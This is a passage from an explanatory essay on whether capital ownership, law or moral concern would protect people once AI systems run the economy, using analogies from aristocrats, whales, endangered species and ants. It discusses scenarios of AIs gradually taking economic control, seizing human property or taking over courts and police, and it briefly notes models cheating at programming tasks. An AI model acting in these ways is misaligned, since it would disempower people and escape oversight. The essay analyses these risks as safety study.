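The gorillas also can't dismiss a trustee who cheats them or misunderstands what they want. Adastra, which helped to build the model, says the AI identified the gorillas' true priorities more accurately than scientists did, but it's hard to see how anyone could check this. Gilman and Rusagara (2024) support the idea but acknowledge in Brookings' *Interspecies money is here* that it needs safeguards against theft and irresponsible trustees. Tehanu hasn't settled whether the account should belong to an individual,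 a species or a whole landscape, according to Finextra's *Creating green jobs through biodiversity conservation*.

Unlike the gorillas, people can read a bank statement and sue a trustee. But if people no longer understood the economy and AI systems managed their money, they would have some of the gorillas' difficulty in telling good management from bad.

### Would owning capital keep people safe?

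Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that money will buy more once AI replaces labour. Today talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and was better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. Talented people are scarce, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work on someone else's project. But a company could run as many copies of a talented AI as it could afford computers for. Whoever owned a lot of capital would then have an advantage that newcomers couldn't overcome through hard work.

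Owning capital would protect those who have it, but most people own very little. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to concentrate wealth among the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors. According to Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), they think preventing extreme inequality would take a global tax that rises with a person's capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that only a small fraction of people will own capital, but argues against the idea that humans would be economically disempowered, since those owners would still receive a large income. Their income is a reason for optimism about humanity's total wealth, but not about people who own no shares.

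Owners may not stay powerful either. Like Duvenaud, Beren (2024) begins *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* with the landed aristocrats, and tries to explain why they lost power even though they owned almost everything.

One reason is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Aristocrats owned farmland, but most of the growth came from factories and railways. They could have sold land and invested in industry, but nobody could buy a share of every promising firm in advance. Many successful industrialists also started with a small loan and never needed a rich investor. People who own today's companies could similarly miss most of the growth if it comes from firms that AIs start themselves.

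Landlords also knew less about factories than about farms. A landlord who knew what a field yielded could set the rent high enough to take nearly all of the tenant's surplus. But an industrialist knew far better than the landlord how much a factory would earn on a particular site, and so kept much of the surplus. Beren expects AIs to build up capital of their own in the same way, even if people own everything at the start.

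A small loss repeated many times can make a large difference. Suppose people begin by owning the whole economy, and it then doubles ten times. If they keep only a fraction c of the gains on their wealth, and AIs keep the rest, people's wealth is multiplied by 1 + c at each doubling. After n doublings their share of the economy is

**((1 + c) / 2)ⁿ**

| Fraction of the gains people keep | Their wealth after ten doublings | Their share of the economy |
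|---|---|---|
| 99% | 974 times as much | 95% |
| 50% | 58 times as much | 6% |
| 10% | 2.6 times as much | 0.3% |

Beren thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of the value in today's economy, which would put people somewhere below the middle row. They would be far richer than they are now but have very little influence over where the economy went. Beren accepts this, and expects living standards to rise for a long time while people gradually lose control.

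Whether they would stay comfortable depends on prices. If land and energy prices rose as fast as the economy grew, they would be 1,024 times as high after the economy had doubled ten times. Someone whose wealth had grown 58-fold could then buy only about 6% as much land or energy as before. A person who already owned a house, some farmland and solar panels would be safer than someone who owned shares of the same value and had to buy these things later.

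People can also keep formal ownership after losing real control. Shareholders today mostly rely on managers who know the business much better, and intervene only when something goes badly wrong. Beren expects AI managers to widen this gap, so that people could lose control of companies well before losing their shares. Beren proposes preventing the creation of AIs that can pursue long-term aims and support themselves independently of people. This remedy relies on law and engineering rather than ownership.

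### Why AIs might respect the property of people they don't need

All of this assumes that AIs would honour people's property. Salib and Goldstein's case in *AI Rights for Human Safety* depends partly on AIs gaining from trade with people. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes the bolder argument that AIs with property rights of their own would leave people's property alone even if people had become completely useless.

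Alaska's wealth is worth about $1 trillion, and the other 49 American states could change the law to seize it or easily win a war for it. Assadi argues that they don't mainly because people in every other state would wonder whether theirs was next, and would stop working and investing. After the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories in Russia, industrial output fell by about 80%, though civil war and the aftermath of the First World War caused some of that. If many kinds of AI held property, each would have a similar reason to object when other AIs robbed people.

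AIs could try to limit the damage by robbing only those who contribute nothing. Filan (2026), in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, puts this objection to Assadi, who replies that today's productive AIs wouldn't want a rule that anyone obsolete loses everything, because they can expect better models to make them obsolete too.

This is an ingenious answer, but AIs could adopt a rule that protected obsolete AIs and not people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that people who see a farmer take a hen's eggs don't conclude that he is a thief. They also expect AIs to have ways of trusting each other that people can't share, such as inspecting each other's minds. They compare human ownership of an AI economy to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. Such laws probably wouldn't last, though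 nobody can say when they would change.

Human history gives their objection some support. British law protected slaveholders' property for generations while treating other people as property, and when Britain abolished slavery, it compensated only the slaveholders. A legal system could distinguish people from AIs at least as easily as British law distinguished slaveholders from the people they enslaved.

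Assadi's argument works better if people own little. Suppose seizing human property would have a one in a hundred chance of causing a panic that shrinks the AIs' economy by 20%, for an average loss of 0.2%. The seizure would be worth that risk to the AIs if people owned half of the economy, but not if they owned 0.1%. So the dilution that Beren describes might make seizure less likely, unless people still own something the AIs particularly want, such as land near power stations.

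The speed of AI progress matters too. Assadi thinks that if one AI suddenly became far more capable than everyone else, it would not need to reassure other agents and would have no reason to respect property. Around the start of 2026, Assadi put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%, while admitting the data were extremely noisy. Assadi's worst historical example is Tasmania, where British settlers in the 1800s dispossessed a people who had no part in their legal system. People and AIs would be in a better position if they had already spent years using the same banks, courts and contracts. Owning shares in the same funds would help further, because nobody could seize people's shares without disturbing the rest.

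### Trading with ants

The AI researcher Katja Grace, whom Assadi cites, thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't explain the job or the pay to them. Ants could do a lot of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. A million ants eat roughly two kilos of food a day, so their daily wages would come to a few dollars' worth of sugar. People often say that a superintelligence would no more trade with us than we trade with ants, but AIs could explain the job and the pay to us.

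Grace is right that being weaker and less intelligent doesn't make trade impossible. But communication doesn't guarantee payment. Horses and elephants learned to follow instructions, and their owners kept the earnings. Enslaved people on sugar estates could have understood any offer, but planters mostly used force. A stronger party trades when it gets more from willing partners than from coercion, and when no substitute does the job for less. If ants could understand a contract, a firm would still stop hiring them once a small robot could clean its pipes more cheaply.

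Filan also objects that animals seem to understand that they don't want to be killed, and we kill pigs anyway. Assadi answers that animals don't themselves respect a right not to be killed, and that most people have never considered that stronger beings might one day treat them as they treat animals, whereas AIs would know that stronger AIs were coming. Filan replies that many people who work on the risks of AI have thought about this and still eat meat.

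### Bans that worked and bans that needed a budget

Legal protection has a better record with animals than ownership does, partly because governments have used it for much longer. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation* (Zerbini et al., 2019) estimates that the humpback whales that breed off Brazil had fallen to about 450 by the 1950s and then recovered to around 25,000, over 90% of their original number. Their protection didn't depend on money made from them, and neither did the recovery of Peru's vicuñas, which multiplied before anyone could legally sell their fibre.

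The International Whaling Commission's 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling deserves only part of the credit. Governments had already banned humpback hunting in the 1960s. The moratorium extended protection to species that whalers were still hunting in large numbers.

North Atlantic right whales have done much worse. Governments banned hunting them in 1935, but fewer than 400 remain, because ships hit them and fishing ropes entangle them. A ban on killing does little to prevent unintended harm, so a law against killing people wouldn't help those who could no longer afford food because data centres had outbid them for land and energy.

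The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 restricts harm to the species it lists. In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act*, Greenwald and colleagues (2019) estimated that it had prevented about 291 extinctions. They had to assume how many species would have died out without it, and most of them worked for an organisation that campaigns for the law. In *The effectiveness of the US endangered species act*, Ferraro, McIntosh and Ospina (2007) compared listed species with similar unlisted ones. Species did better after listing if the government also spent substantial money on them, but those listed without much funding tended to do worse than similar unlisted species.

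Legal protection can make things worse. In the southeastern United States, the red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and the Endangered Species Act can stop a landowner from logging once the birds arrive. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) reports that North Carolina owners whose land was near woodpecker colonies cut their trees at a younger age, before any birds could move in.

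A law that makes people expensive can have the same effect. If a firm had to support everyone it hired for life, it would have good reason to hire nobody. If an AI-run state had to support every resident, it might turn away migrants and discourage people from having children. Spreading the cost through a general tax avoids much of this problem, since no firm or landowner can escape the tax by keeping people away.

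### Who enforces the law?

The Soviet Union signed the international whaling rules, but the inspectors who sailed with its fleets worked for the same government as the whalers. Soviet ships killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported, including many from protected species. The cheating mostly stopped after 1972, when whaling countries began placing observers on each other's ships.

Outside pressure also made Japan accept the moratorium. Japan had formally objected, which would have exempted its fleet, but withdrew the objection when the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. The United States didn't need whales, but its voters cared about them and its government could use the fishing grounds as leverage. Japan continued to kill whales under scientific research permits, and left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial whaling.

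So enforcers don't have to need the people they protect, but they do need some reason to act. People currently give each other that reason, as voters, judges and police officers. If AI systems took over the police and courts, protection would depend on whether those systems followed the law when nobody could make them. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* thinks property and government could carry over into an AI economy without being redesigned if AIs keep following their developers' written instructions, which tell them to obey the law. Another commenter replies that models which cheat at programming tasks haven't really absorbed their instructions.

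Exceptions can also weaken legal protection. Undark's *Precious Cargo* describes how an American laboratory asked to send a British wildlife park eight chimpanzees protected by the Endangered Species Act. The laboratory sent the government a three-paragraph letter, $100 and 41 pages of supporting information, and eventually received an export permit. By then, one of the chimpanzees had died. This is only one case, and the move may have been good for the animals, but a protected group that can't object has to rely on an official to examine the paperwork carefully.

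The chimpanzees' history also gives some hope to anyone who fears becoming useless. An industry that uses animals has a reason to oppose protecting them, and that opposition can fade when the animals are no longer useful. The US government gave captive chimpanzees full protection under the act in 2015, after American laboratories had largely stopped using them for medical research. Most countries that voted for the whaling moratorium had no whaling industry left. Drug companies still bleed horseshoe crabs, which have no such protection.

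### Does paying people to care make them care less?

Economists call it crowding out when payment weakens a motive people already had. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known field experiment, in which six of ten Israeli day-care centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six centres roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw lateness as a service they could buy. The rate stayed at the higher level after the fine ended.

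Conservation payments could do the same to people's care for nature. Rode, Gómez-Baggethun and Krause (2015) reviewed the evidence in *Motivation crowding by economic incentives in conservation policy*. They found that payments sometimes weakened people's other motives and sometimes strengthened them, with more evidence of weakening. But few studies had recorded what people cared about before the payments began, so it's hard to say how common either effect is.

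In *Motivational Crowding in Sustainable Development Interventions*, Agrawal, Chhatre and Gerber (2015) asked the same villagers in northern India over time why they protected forests. Those who received private income from a development project were more likely to switch from environmental reasons to economic ones.

Stopping a payment doesn't always do lasting damage. Carrilho and colleagues (2022), in *Permanence of avoided deforestation in a Transamazon REDD+ project*, studied Brazilian smallholders whose payments for keeping forest had ended. The smallholders started clearing trees again at about the usual rate, but they didn't rush to clear the forest they had saved. The payments had saved some forest while they lasted, without noticeably changing how much people valued it afterwards.

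We don't know whether crowding out would happen with AI, because it is a finding about human psychology. An AI might keep its concern for people separate from how much money they bring in. However, training an AI mainly to earn money from people could teach it to treat them as sources of income. A human manager who spends years judging people by their revenue might also find it easier to drop those who stop producing any.

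### How much concern would be enough?

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that even if AIs acquired something like the human wish to preserve nature, things still wouldn't go well for us. People protect pandas but neglect the giant earwig. Many would also gladly change parts of nature, for instance by altering parasitic wasps so that their larvae no longer eat other animals alive. An AI with a similar drive might preserve a version of humanity that it preferred, perhaps without loneliness or without music.

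*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful because sparing people could take very few of an AI's resources. The essay points out that endangered species tend to be the ones that take a lot of resources to protect, and suggests that AIs trained on human writing might care about us at least as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us wouldn't want to let such a civilisation die out if we could save it with almost no effort.

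Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all the rest would give up very little by leaving us ours. The same fraction of a $200 billion fortune is about $90. A commenter on the essay objects that billionaires don't give even such small sums to everyone who could use them. But humanity would be a single conspicuous claimant, not one of billions. People sometimes pay to save a whole group, as African Parks did with John Hume's rhinos.

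Timing is a bigger problem, because AIs would start out on Earth and might want its land, metals and energy before they could reach resources elsewhere. If an AI's wealth grew by 10% a year, it would lose about 0.03% of that wealth by waiting a day, around 600,000 times what it would lose by leaving us our sunlight. To protect people, its concern for them would therefore have to be much stronger in the first years than later.

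A very stingy AI might also preserve humanity without preserving anyone now alive. One possibility raised in discussion of the essay is that the AI could store our genetic data and cultural records, and recreate people later when there was more room. Moral concern would rule this out if it were for individual people, and not only for the survival of the species.

### What can be combined with usefulness?

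Usefulness can help people gain ownership for a while, since they can buy land and shares with their wages. Ownership also gives them more bargaining power, because someone who can live on savings can refuse a bad job. Those who need workers therefore sometimes try to stop them from owning much. In 1836, as the end of apprenticeship approached, Britain's colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, told Caribbean governors to keep the price of Crown land high enough that freed people would go on working on the estates. An AI-controlled actor that needed people's work could have the same motive to keep them poor.

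Law and revenue can support each other when the law sets the limits and the revenue helps pay for enforcement. Mountain gorillas have benefited from both, and South China Morning Post's *How a community approach to gorilla conservation benefits apes and humans* reports that their official status has improved from "critically endangered" to "endangered". Revenue undermines law when the limits reduce profits and the industry is strong enough to get them relaxed.

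Moral concern is the hardest to combine with usefulness, because it still gives a reason to support people who have stopped earning, while usefulness does not. A campaign that defends public support by citing people's productivity may succeed now, but it gives opponents a reason to end that support if their productivity falls. Payments that people have a right to can avoid this problem. A retired worker earned a pension by being useful, but the fund still owes it when the worker is no longer economically useful, provided a court will enforce the claim and the fund's managers can't rewrite the terms.
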